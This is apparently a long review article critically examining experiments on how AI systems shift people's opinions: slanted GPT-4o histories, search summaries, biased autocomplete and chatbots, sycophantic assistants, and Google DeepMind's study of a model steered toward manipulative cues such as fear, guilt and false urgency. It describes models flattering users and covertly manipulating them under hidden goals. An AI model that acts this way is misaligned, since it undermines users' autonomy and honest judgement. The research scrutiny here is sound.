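If the four texts had equal numbers of readers, about 478 people read each one. Given the spread of answers in this study, the margin of error on a difference between two texts would then be about 0.09, so an effect of 0.10 would only just exceed it. If a third of each text's readers belonged to each ideological group, the margin within a group would be about 0.16. The liberal summaries had effects of 0.18 to 0.21 in all three groups, large enough to be significant. But if the default summaries really moved every group's answers by 0.10, each group would have only about a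 22% chance of showing a significant effect, and nearly half of such experiments would find no significant effect in any group.

Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, and found "moderate support" for no effect in each group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the result depends on the range of possible effects that the analysis compares with zero. A default range that many psychologists use includes many effects far larger than 0.10, so with that range, an observed effect of exactly 0.10 in a third of the sample would still favour zero by about four to one.

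The results are therefore consistent with a small effect on everyone, or with a larger effect on one group and none on the others. The overall effect was only just significant, so it could also be due to chance. Detecting an effect of 0.10 within each group would require several times as many readers.

The conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservative readers. The Bayesian analysis strongly supported no effect on liberal readers. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leaning and produced less persuasive text, but they did not test this explanation.

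### Two events, one model and Wikipedia

Both events were protests for causes usually associated with the left. A summary sympathetic to protesters in general would make readers' opinions more liberal in both cases, even if the model had no political lean. To check this, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a wider range of events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. It usually gave these a liberal framing too, which counts against the idea that it favours whoever is protesting. The framing also persisted when they removed the instruction to act as a historian and teacher. These checks covered only the texts, so the evidence of an effect on readers comes from only two events.

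The significance tests indicate how much the result might vary with other readers of the same summaries, but not with summaries of other events. For example, GPT-4o's summaries of the moon landing or the New Deal might not change any reader's opinions. The results also may not hold for another model, since training can change a model's political lean.

Wikipedia was the reference text, and no group answered the questions without reading anything, so we can't tell from the averages whether the default summaries made readers more liberal, Wikipedia made them more conservative, or both. The difference between the two is still enough for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or look up Wikipedia.

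Some of the shift may not be induced bias. If GPT-4o mentioned a grievance of the strikers that Wikipedia left out, a reader might reasonably become more sympathetic to strikes. To separate the effect of wording from that of information, researchers would have to compare summaries that state the same facts.

### Summaries at the top of a search page

Search engines show AI summaries to people who may never have meant to consult a model. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing the benefits of the practice in question, some had one stressing its harms, and the control pages had none. Because the researchers set the stance of each summary, the experiment measures how far people follow a search summary, but not whether the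 summaries that search engines actually produce are slanted.

The control group shows what a summary adds to an ordinary page of results, which the history experiment could not show. The table gives Cohen's d for each comparison with the control group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25* | −0.27* |
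| Intention to act | 0.09 | −0.21* |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 | −0.23* |

Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced all three outcomes. Their main test, which combines the two stances, supports this, but a summary of benefits alone had a significant effect only on attitudes. When the researchers compared the two stances directly, the strength of their effects did not differ significantly for any outcome, so the results don't establish that warnings change behaviour while encouragement changes only opinions.

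The position of the summary had a smaller effect. A summary at the top of the page moved attitudes more than one in the middle, but intentions and policy support did not differ significantly. Summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who trusted AI more, and of people who knew less about the issue.

People also change their minds after a direct answer from a model. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recorded participants' beliefs before and after they read AI responses in a fact-checking task and an opinion task. In 21% of cases, participants switched to the AI's opposing position. Some of these switches may have been justified, so the 21% is not a rate of induced bias.

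### Comparing the effects

The purchase result is a difference between two percentages, so it needs converting before it can stand beside the others. The odds of buying were 0.837/0.163 = 5.13 with the summary and 0.523/0.477 = 1.10 with the review, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.7. A standard formula turns this into Cohen's d:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 / π = 1.54 × 0.55 ≈ 0.85

| Texts compared | Who or what set the tone | Outcome | Cohen's d |
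|---|---|---|---|
| Summary that turned positive, original review | Model, but researchers selected extreme cases | Choice of product | 0.85 |
| Search page with and without a summary | Researchers | Attitude to a health issue | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Liberal GPT-4o history, Wikipedia | Instructions to the model | Political opinion | 0.28 |
| Default GPT-4o history, Wikipedia | Model | Political opinion | 0.14 |

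Cohen's d is easier to understand as the chance that a random reader from one group scores higher than a random reader from the other, where 50% would mean no difference. With a d of 0.14, a reader of the default history has about a 54% chance of being more liberal than a reader of Wikipedia. With a d of 0.85, the corresponding chance is about 73%. The table omits the Amazon experiment because that experiment measured changes within each person, and dividing those changes by their spread would give a different kind of d.

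The smallest effect, 0.14, comes from the only experiment in the table that used a model's output without telling the model which side to take or picking out extreme examples. It is therefore the most relevant figure for ordinary summaries, although it applies to one model and two events. The purchase experiment better shows what can happen when a summary gets the verdict wrong.

Several other factors may help explain the gap. People are much more likely to have long-standing views on strikes than a firm opinion about a particular brand of headlamp. The readers of GPT-4o's histories were compared with readers of another competent summary, and those two texts probably differed far less than a negative review and a positive summary of it. Small experiments can also easily produce estimates that are much too high or too low. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

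### How long the effects last and whether people act on them

Shu and colleagues asked for opinions straight after each text, and the whole Amazon survey took about ten minutes. A shift of a tenth of a point may disappear by the next day. It could also grow if someone reads many summaries with the same lean, or stay small if different models and sources lean in different directions. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later and have some of them read more summaries in the meantime.

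The shoppers in the Amazon experiment did not spend their own money. They chose for an imaginary friend, which was meant to reduce the influence of personal budgets and tastes. Real buyers can compare prices, put off the decision and look at the distribution of star ratings, which several participants asked to see. An experiment also makes people read a text that they might skim or ignore at home, which could make its effect look larger than it would be in practice.

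Alessa suggested to UC San Diego that the impact could be "much more extreme" when the stakes are high, and gave Live Science the examples of health records and school admissions. We can't tell from the purchase experiment whether this is true. A doctor who gets a wrong impression from a summary of a patient's record may do more harm than a misled shopper, but may also be more likely to check the original. One participant in the Amazon experiment wrote that "Actual human feedback is important when making big purchases", which suggests that some people would rely less on a summary when a mistake would matter more.

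Researchers can use sales data to study real decisions. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* notes that AI summaries of reviews pick out common themes, which fake reviews may repeat more often than authentic ones. It hypothesizes that sellers who use fake reviews receive more positive summaries and gain more sales as a result. Such a study can follow purchases over months, but the researchers do not control who sees which summary, so they have to rule out other reasons those sellers' sales might grow.

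## Experiments with assistants that favour one side or agree with the user

The histories GPT-4o wrote by default changed readers' opinions so little that an experiment with 1,912 people could barely detect the change. Many researchers get around this problem by instructing a model to favour one side or agree with the user. They randomly assign people to that model or to a comparison, then ask for their opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups shows the effect of the slant.

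This design measures how far a slanted assistant moves opinions, but not how often ordinary assistants are slanted. Suppose a slanted assistant moves opinions by half a point. If ordinary assistants were that slanted in one conversation out of five, the average shift across all conversations would be 0.1 points. If they were that slanted in one out of a thousand, it would be 0.0005 points. The experiment's results are compatible with either rate. Instructing a model to be slanted may also produce a stronger slant than it would show by default. The same limit applies to Google DeepMind's manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues.

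### Autocomplete with a slant

Some assistants influence people while they are writing rather than reading. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one answer, and had 500 other people judge the opinions in the finished posts. People with the slanted assistant were twice as likely as unassisted writers to write a paragraph agreeing with it, according to Waldron (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023). They were also more likely to report that opinion in a survey afterwards.

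Several members of that team later ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their plans before collecting data. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

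In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words each, all in favour of testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing, but had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

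On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the unassisted group. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. They are not a random sample, because they chose to ignore the suggestions. However, people who reject arguments for testing are probably more sceptical of testing than average, which would make a shift in favour of it harder to find.

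Autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list. In the history experiment by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o may have changed opinions by mentioning facts that Wikipedia left out. In the autocomplete experiment, both groups saw the model's arguments, so new information alone can't explain the extra shift. But the comparison does not isolate the act of writing, because a list read once is easy to forget, while the suggestions kept appearing as people decided what to say next.

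The second experiment measured how each person's opinion changed. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the task, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued with a claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not.

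Roughly three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them. Neither a warning about the bias before the task nor an explanation straight afterwards made any difference to the shift. The failure of the explanation is also a problem for researchers, because experiments that mislead participants usually rely on a debriefing to undo the effects.

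Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to find out why opinions shifted, and listed three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from what they have written, or have the assistant's arguments fresher in mind. The effect on people who accepted no suggestions fits the third explanation best, although the suggestions could have changed what those people wrote in their own words.

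*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how this might happen. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant had already determined which ideas they considered. A writer can therefore judge every suggestion sensibly and still produce a one-sided text. This is framing by omission, as in the tablet summary, except that here the writer never thinks of the missing points. The paper does not establish cause and effect, and it notes that neutral predictive text may not influence people in this way.

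### Chatbots that favour one party

Chatbot users, unlike autocomplete users, can ask for the other side of an argument. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether people resist a slant better in conversation. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo, without mentioning that it might be biased.

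In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure political topics, discussed each with the chatbot, and gave their opinion again. Liberals usually support one topic (multifamily housing, or a wildlife law called the Lacey Act) and conservatives the other (covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, or acting alone in foreign policy). The table shows the odds of a shift in the conservative direction, relative to the odds for people who used the neutral chatbot. A value of 1 means no difference, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. The values come from the published regression coefficients.

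| Topic | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually backed by conservatives | Democrats | 0.43* | 2.7* |
| Usually backed by conservatives | Republicans | 0.45* | 1.2 |
| Usually backed by liberals | Democrats | 1.0 | 4.2* |
| Usually backed by liberals | Republicans | 1.2 | 4.1* |

The conservative chatbot shifted Democrats' views on both kinds of topic. By contrast, GPT-4o's conservative histories had no effect on liberal readers in the experiment by Shu and colleagues. Few people have firm views on the Lacey Act, which may explain why party loyalty did so little to limit the chatbot's effect.

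On the topics that liberals usually back, the liberal chatbot had no more effect than the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues report that the neutral chatbot had already moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, so the liberal version could add little. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral chatbot had looked centrist and declined to take a stance on 76% of the questions. A model that avoids taking sides when asked directly can evidently still shift people's views when it explains a topic. The table therefore compares the slanted chatbots with a baseline that was also slanted.

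In the other task, participants acted as a mayor and divided leftover funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They submitted a first plan, discussed it with the chatbot, and submitted a final one. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved about 8.5% of the money from education and welfare to safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot moved about as much the other way. These are changes from each group's first plan, but 12 of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot were also significant.

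In Fisher and colleagues' study, the largest changes to the budget came from people whose chatbot opposed their party, and Republicans did not respond significantly to the conservative chatbot on conservative topics. These results don't support the claim in their discussion that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics.

The transcripts show that the slant lay in which aspects of the budget each version stressed. The conservative chatbot, for instance, talked more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. All three versions used persuasion techniques such as appeals to values or authority about equally often, as labelled by GPT-4. Nearly half the participants in the budget task asked the chatbot for its opinion, so many of them invited the influence. In the topic task, about 81% began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% wanted an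 opinion.

### Rewording a claim while keeping the facts

In both the autocomplete and the chatbot experiments, the slanted text differed in its arguments as well as its wording. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to hold the content fixed. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to do this in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, using 191,817 factual claims, some true and some false. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote each claim in five styles, such as emotional or appealing to authority, with instructions not to add facts. A second model then checked that the meaning was the same.

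The paper is mainly about training models to simulate gullible readers, but it includes a test on real people. Participants judged whether claims were true without looking anything up, and rated their own confidence and their familiarity with the topic. They made 2,400 judgements, half on true claims and half on false ones, and accepted about 63% of the claims as true.

The style of the claim had a significant effect on how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but not true ones (p = 0.23). This does not establish that wording increases acceptance of false claims more than true ones, which would be worrying, because a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another do not show that the two groups differ. The p-value of 0.038 is also close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the test treats all 2,400 judgements as independent, which they are not if the same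 people judged many claims.

De Lima and colleagues report that framing effects appeared only when people felt familiar with the topic. For this result, they tested whether people accepted false claims more than half the time. People who felt highly familiar with the topic did so for the emotional and prestige styles, but they also accepted 66% of false claims in the original, unframed wording. A rate above 50% therefore doesn't show that a style made a claim more convincing, which would require comparing each style with the original wording.

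The rewording also changed the content of at least one of the paper's examples. The original says that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version calls Texas "the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist" and drops the city. If the original had named the wrong Texan city, this rewording would have made a false claim true, and a reader would have been right to accept it. Losing details in this way could affect false claims more than true ones, because a true claim usually stays true when it is made vaguer.

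### How people pick up a bias from a machine

Most of these experiments measure opinions after a single session with an assistant. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied what happens when people see a biased system's answers hundreds of times. In their best-known result, participants changed 32.72% of their answers when the system disagreed with them. The task used pictures of faces, and the system was an image classifier rather than a language model. Another of their experiments used a text-to-image system, which produces pictures from written instructions, so neither system wrote text for participants to read.

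The face experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
2. The researchers trained the classifier on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time, so it amplified the bias.
3. New participants judged 300 groups of faces. After each answer, they saw the classifier's and could change their own.

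The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers it learned from were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". With no pattern to learn, the best strategy is to always give the more common answer, and the classifier did that. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight majority of "more sad", it did not amplify the bias.

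The 32.72% is not a rate of induced bias. It was reasonable for participants to take some notice of the classifier, whose answers matched the true average 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the training answers from the first stage. Participants also changed 0.3% of their answers when the classifier agreed with them, and people in a separate test changed about 4% of theirs when they saw no second opinion.

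The answers participants gave before seeing the classifier's response are better evidence of bias. Participants began with almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time, but this rose to 61.4% in the last block of the experiment. They had learned the classifier's tendency and were applying it themselves. Bias did not increase when the same procedure used other people's answers instead of the classifier's.

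*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* offers a closer parallel with language models. Participants chose traits for male and female characters, first alone and then with recommendations. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions to explain the recommendations, which reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or were neutral. The reinforcing descriptions made people's choices more stereotyped, and the challenging ones reversed the stereotype. The effect was about as large as in an earlier experiment without explanations, so the model's prose seems to have added little to the recommendations.

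That experiment shows influence in both directions, but it compares choices made without help to choices made with recommendations. It does not show the full loop, in which people's biased answers train a system that then influences other people. None of these experiments has traced that loop with a language model.

### Assistants that take the user's side

A sycophantic assistant agrees with both liberals and conservatives, so its effects on their opinions could cancel out completely in an average. Researchers instead measure how certain people become, or how far their opinions end up from the middle of the scale.

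*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants said how strongly they supported a position, such as gun control, and how sure they were, then were assigned to different chatbots. People whose chatbots were instructed to validate them became more extreme and more certain than the comparison groups, and rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People found chatbots that disagreed with them less enjoyable and were less willing to use them again, but their views did not become less extreme. Particle.news summarises the results in *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*.

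People may act on the advice an assistant gives them about a personal conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked four posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had defended them. Participants read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum.

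In the remaining experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They then rated how much they thought they were in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows the differences between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic groups on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
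|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who read a sycophantic reply also apologised or admitted fault in fewer of their messages to the other person in the dispute (50%, compared with 75% in the other group). The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so omission may be part of the explanation here too.

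The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants in the first two experiments knew only a short description of somebody else's dispute, while people in the live chat could draw on their own memories. The published confidence intervals imply a Cohen's d in the live chat of about 0.6 for belief in being right and 0.3 for willingness to repair. Both are well above the 0.14 for GPT-4o's default histories.

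### What the flattering chatbot was compared with

Part of that difference comes from the comparison group, because the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment was critical rather than neutral. In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 1.04 points therefore measure the difference between people who were told they were right and people who were told they were wrong. If the two chatbots moved people equally far in opposite directions, flattery would account for only half of that difference.

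Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreement did not make people less extreme, which suggests that flattery could account for more than half the gap. But it may be harder to make someone's political opinions less extreme than to make them less confident about a quarrel with a friend.

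It is also unclear who was right in the live experiment, because nobody had judged the participants' real conflicts, which the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity. For the Reddit posts, the forum's verdict served as a standard, and the sycophantic replies moved people away from it. In the live experiment, some participants may have been in the right, and the critical chatbot could have biased them. The experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict changes how people see their own disputes, but not that the flattered group ended up further from the truth.

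The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so it was realistic in that respect. GPT-4o also wrote the sycophantic replies to the Reddit posts without being told to flatter, so the first two experiments tested latent bias, though only on cases that the researchers had picked because the model disagreed with the forum.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and, in the live chat, were 13% more willing to use it again. This gives companies a reason to keep their models sycophantic, especially if they train them on users' ratings. However, the alternative was a chatbot that called participants' behaviour morally unacceptable, so these percentages do not show how people would choose between a flattering assistant and a tactful, balanced one.

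### Whether people notice the slant

In most of these experiments, many participants did not recognise the slant. Only 54% of the people who talked to one of Fisher's biased chatbots identified it as biased. Users of the sycophantic chatbot in Cheng's live experiment called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as users of the critical one did.

People can recognise flattery when asked about it in detail. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The highly sycophantic chatbots scored higher than the others, with a Cohen's d of 2.32, which means a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. However, the chatbots were designed to differ strongly, and the questionnaire drew attention to flattery in a way that asking a chatbot for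 advice about a quarrel does not.

Noticing the bias may not protect people much from it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant evidence that people who detected the bias were less affected, although they warn that their sample may have been too small to tell. Participants also judged whether the chatbot was biased only after talking to it, so those who resisted its arguments might have been more likely to call it biased. Randomly choosing which participants to warn about the bias avoids this problem.

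| Experiment | What people learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, autocomplete | The assistant is biased (told before or after writing) | No reduction in the shift |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | The reply comes from an AI, not a person | Lower trust, but no significant change in the effect on judgement |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, chatbot on economics | The chatbot is biased against your party | Belief change reduced by 23 to 28% |
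| Vicente and Matute, image classification | The AI makes mistakes | Less bias learned from the AI |

The best evidence that a warning can weaken a language model's influence comes from *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). In its experiment, 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which linked OpenAI's chief executive to the opposing party.

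The warnings about the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than a message that mentioned bias in general and said that AI companies try to correct it. That may help explain why warnings failed with autocomplete, where people learned that the assistant was biased but had no partisan reason to resist it. People who got the strongest warning in the chat also wrote more and argued more, whereas autocomplete users can't argue with the assistant.

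The autocomplete experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from warning writers. If its 1,097 participants were split evenly between four groups, and individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between warned and unwarned writers would be about 0.17 points. Cutting a half-point shift by 28% would reduce it by only 0.14 points. The experiment would detect a reduction that small only about a third of the time, so the two studies' results conflict less than they seem to.

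Less persuasion isn't always an improvement. In the economics experiment, the model was correcting misconceptions, and the warning made people keep more of them. A useful warning would help people reject biased claims while still accepting sound ones, but neither experiment tested for this.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) used a task with correct answers. Participants sorted images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with help from a simulated AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements are equivalent. A general warning also reduced the bias people carried over to later images, which they judged without the AI. But warned participants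 still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

Anyone can check such an image by looking at the colours. Someone writing about the death penalty has no comparable way to tell a biased suggestion from a fair one, so a warning is much less useful to them.

### Whether knowledge helps

Fisher and colleagues suggest that AI education could protect people, because participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed less affected. The evidence is thin, since only one of about a dozen comparisons across the two tasks (Democrats on conservative topics) was significant at the usual level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The paper also describes knowledge as a control variable, which shows only whether knowledgeable people changed their opinions differently on average. Even with more participants, the researchers would need to test how knowledge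 interacts with the type of chatbot to find out whether the slant affected knowledgeable people less.

Other results give little support to the idea that knowing the subject protects people. In the economics experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that self-reported knowledge of the topic changed how well the warnings worked. When De Lima and colleagues asked people to judge claims, those who felt more familiar with a topic were more confident but worse at rejecting false claims. But in Xu and colleagues' search experiment, summaries of a practice's benefits had less effect on people who knew more about the issue.

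The participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, who mostly rated their own knowledge. People can feel familiar with a subject without being experts in it, so these experiments don't show whether an economist would resist a slanted answer about rent control, or whether a family therapist would notice that a chatbot had left out the other person's side of a quarrel.

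## Does frequent manipulative wording predict a larger effect on people?

Counting manipulative sentences in a model's output is much cheaper than testing the model on thousands of people. If the count predicted the model's effect on people, developers could assess it before release from the model's text alone. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind raised this possibility and measured both quantities, which they call propensity (how often the model uses manipulative cues) and efficacy (how far people's beliefs and actions change compared with a control group).

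### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The team ran experiments on three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Every experiment followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they said how far they supported a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they compared a strong supplement that had possible side effects with a milder one.
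2. About a third of the participants read six information cards, and the rest chatted with the model for at least five rounds.
3. Everyone gave their opinion again and then had two chances to act on it. One cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The other used bonus money, which people could donate to a campaign group, invest, or exchange for a trial of the supplement.

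The model always had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. Under explicit steering, its instructions also called for specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, the instructions included only the goal and a ban on inventing information or deceiving anyone. Even this milder condition differs from ordinary use, where a model usually has no side to argue.

The researchers recorded changes of belief in two ways. People who started neutral or on the favoured side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half the remaining distance towards that end of the scale. People who started on the other side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 95 to 55 does not.

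The table shows the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Asterisks mark significant differences from the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
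| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy and finance, talking to the model changed people's beliefs more often than reading the cards did, even when the model had no instructions to manipulate them. Their actions changed less than their beliefs. The clearest effect on spending was in finance, where people became more willing to invest their bonus. But they invested it in whichever mix of funds they had chosen, so they may simply have felt more confident after a long discussion.

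Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as highly effective in finance, where the odds of a strengthened belief were 4.8 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards. That ratio is high largely because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs. The explicitly steered model strengthened beliefs less often in finance than in any other domain.

In health, the non-explicitly steered model strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with more than 4 in the other two subjects, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health topics may have made the model stick closely to its instructions. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, may also have been unusually convincing.

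Part of the model's advantage over the cards may come from the conversational format. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. A chatbot instructed to help people decide for themselves would have been a better control for measuring the effect of steering.

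Results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indians strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to act and to give up money. In policy, Americans strengthened their beliefs and donated more often than the British did.

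Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings about manipulation in one country may not hold in another. That is plausible, but their comparisons between countries combined people who read the cards with people who talked to the model. They show that Indian participants responded differently overall, but not whether the model's advantage over the cards differed in India. Indian participants also saw different policies and funds.

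### Three times as many cues, little extra effect

The team counted cues only in the policy experiments, because it had validated its model judge only on that subject. The judge looked for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
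- false urgency

The study found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. If cues occurred independently across responses, about 84% and 37% of five-response conversations, respectively, would contain at least one.

The extra cues made little difference. Explicit steering flipped 49% of opposing beliefs, compared with 46% under non-explicit steering, and the other three policy outcomes were even closer. None of the four differences was significant. This is the main evidence that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

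The result for flipped beliefs is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points. Explicit steering could have flipped nearly 10 points more beliefs than non-explicit steering, or slightly fewer. It was also significantly more effective at strengthening beliefs in finance, and at strengthening and flipping them in health. Before rounding, the share for explicit steering is higher in all 12 rows of the table, although the same people contribute to several rows.

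Nobody counted the cues in finance and health, so we don't know whether the cues produced that advantage. The non-explicitly steered model was also instructed not to deceive, which may have reduced its effect on people in other ways.

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual policy conversations. People were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the user's surroundings. These are the results after the team corrected a data-filtering error in the first version. If cues work in opposite directions, their total count will predict very little.

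However, this doesn't show that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers did not randomly choose which cues each person saw. A model may use fear because the person is already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped persuade them. Some of the correlations could also be due to chance, since there were dozens of possible pairings of cue and outcome and no correction for multiple tests.

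The users' behaviour seems to affect the cue rate. When another language model played the participant, cues appeared in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated participants interacted differently from real ones. In simulated conversations where the model had no hidden goal and only helped the user decide, the rate was 1.9%. This is the study's closest figure to ordinary use, but the study did not measure how such conversations affect people's beliefs.

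Labelling errors could hide a real relationship too. The judge was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a harder set. On a small sample of the hard cases, Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.05 between experts and laypeople. People evidently don't agree on what counts as a cue in borderline cases, so no judge could count those cues reliably.

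Older research on persuasion also suggests that counting cues would predict little about their effect on readers. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to make a threat sound severe and whether to stress gains or losses. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, equivalent to a Cohen's d of 0.2. Even for choices that helped on average, the range of results to expect from a new study usually included both positive and negative values. A technique that makes one message more persuasive may therefore have no effect in another, or make it less persuasive.

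### Counting factual claims instead

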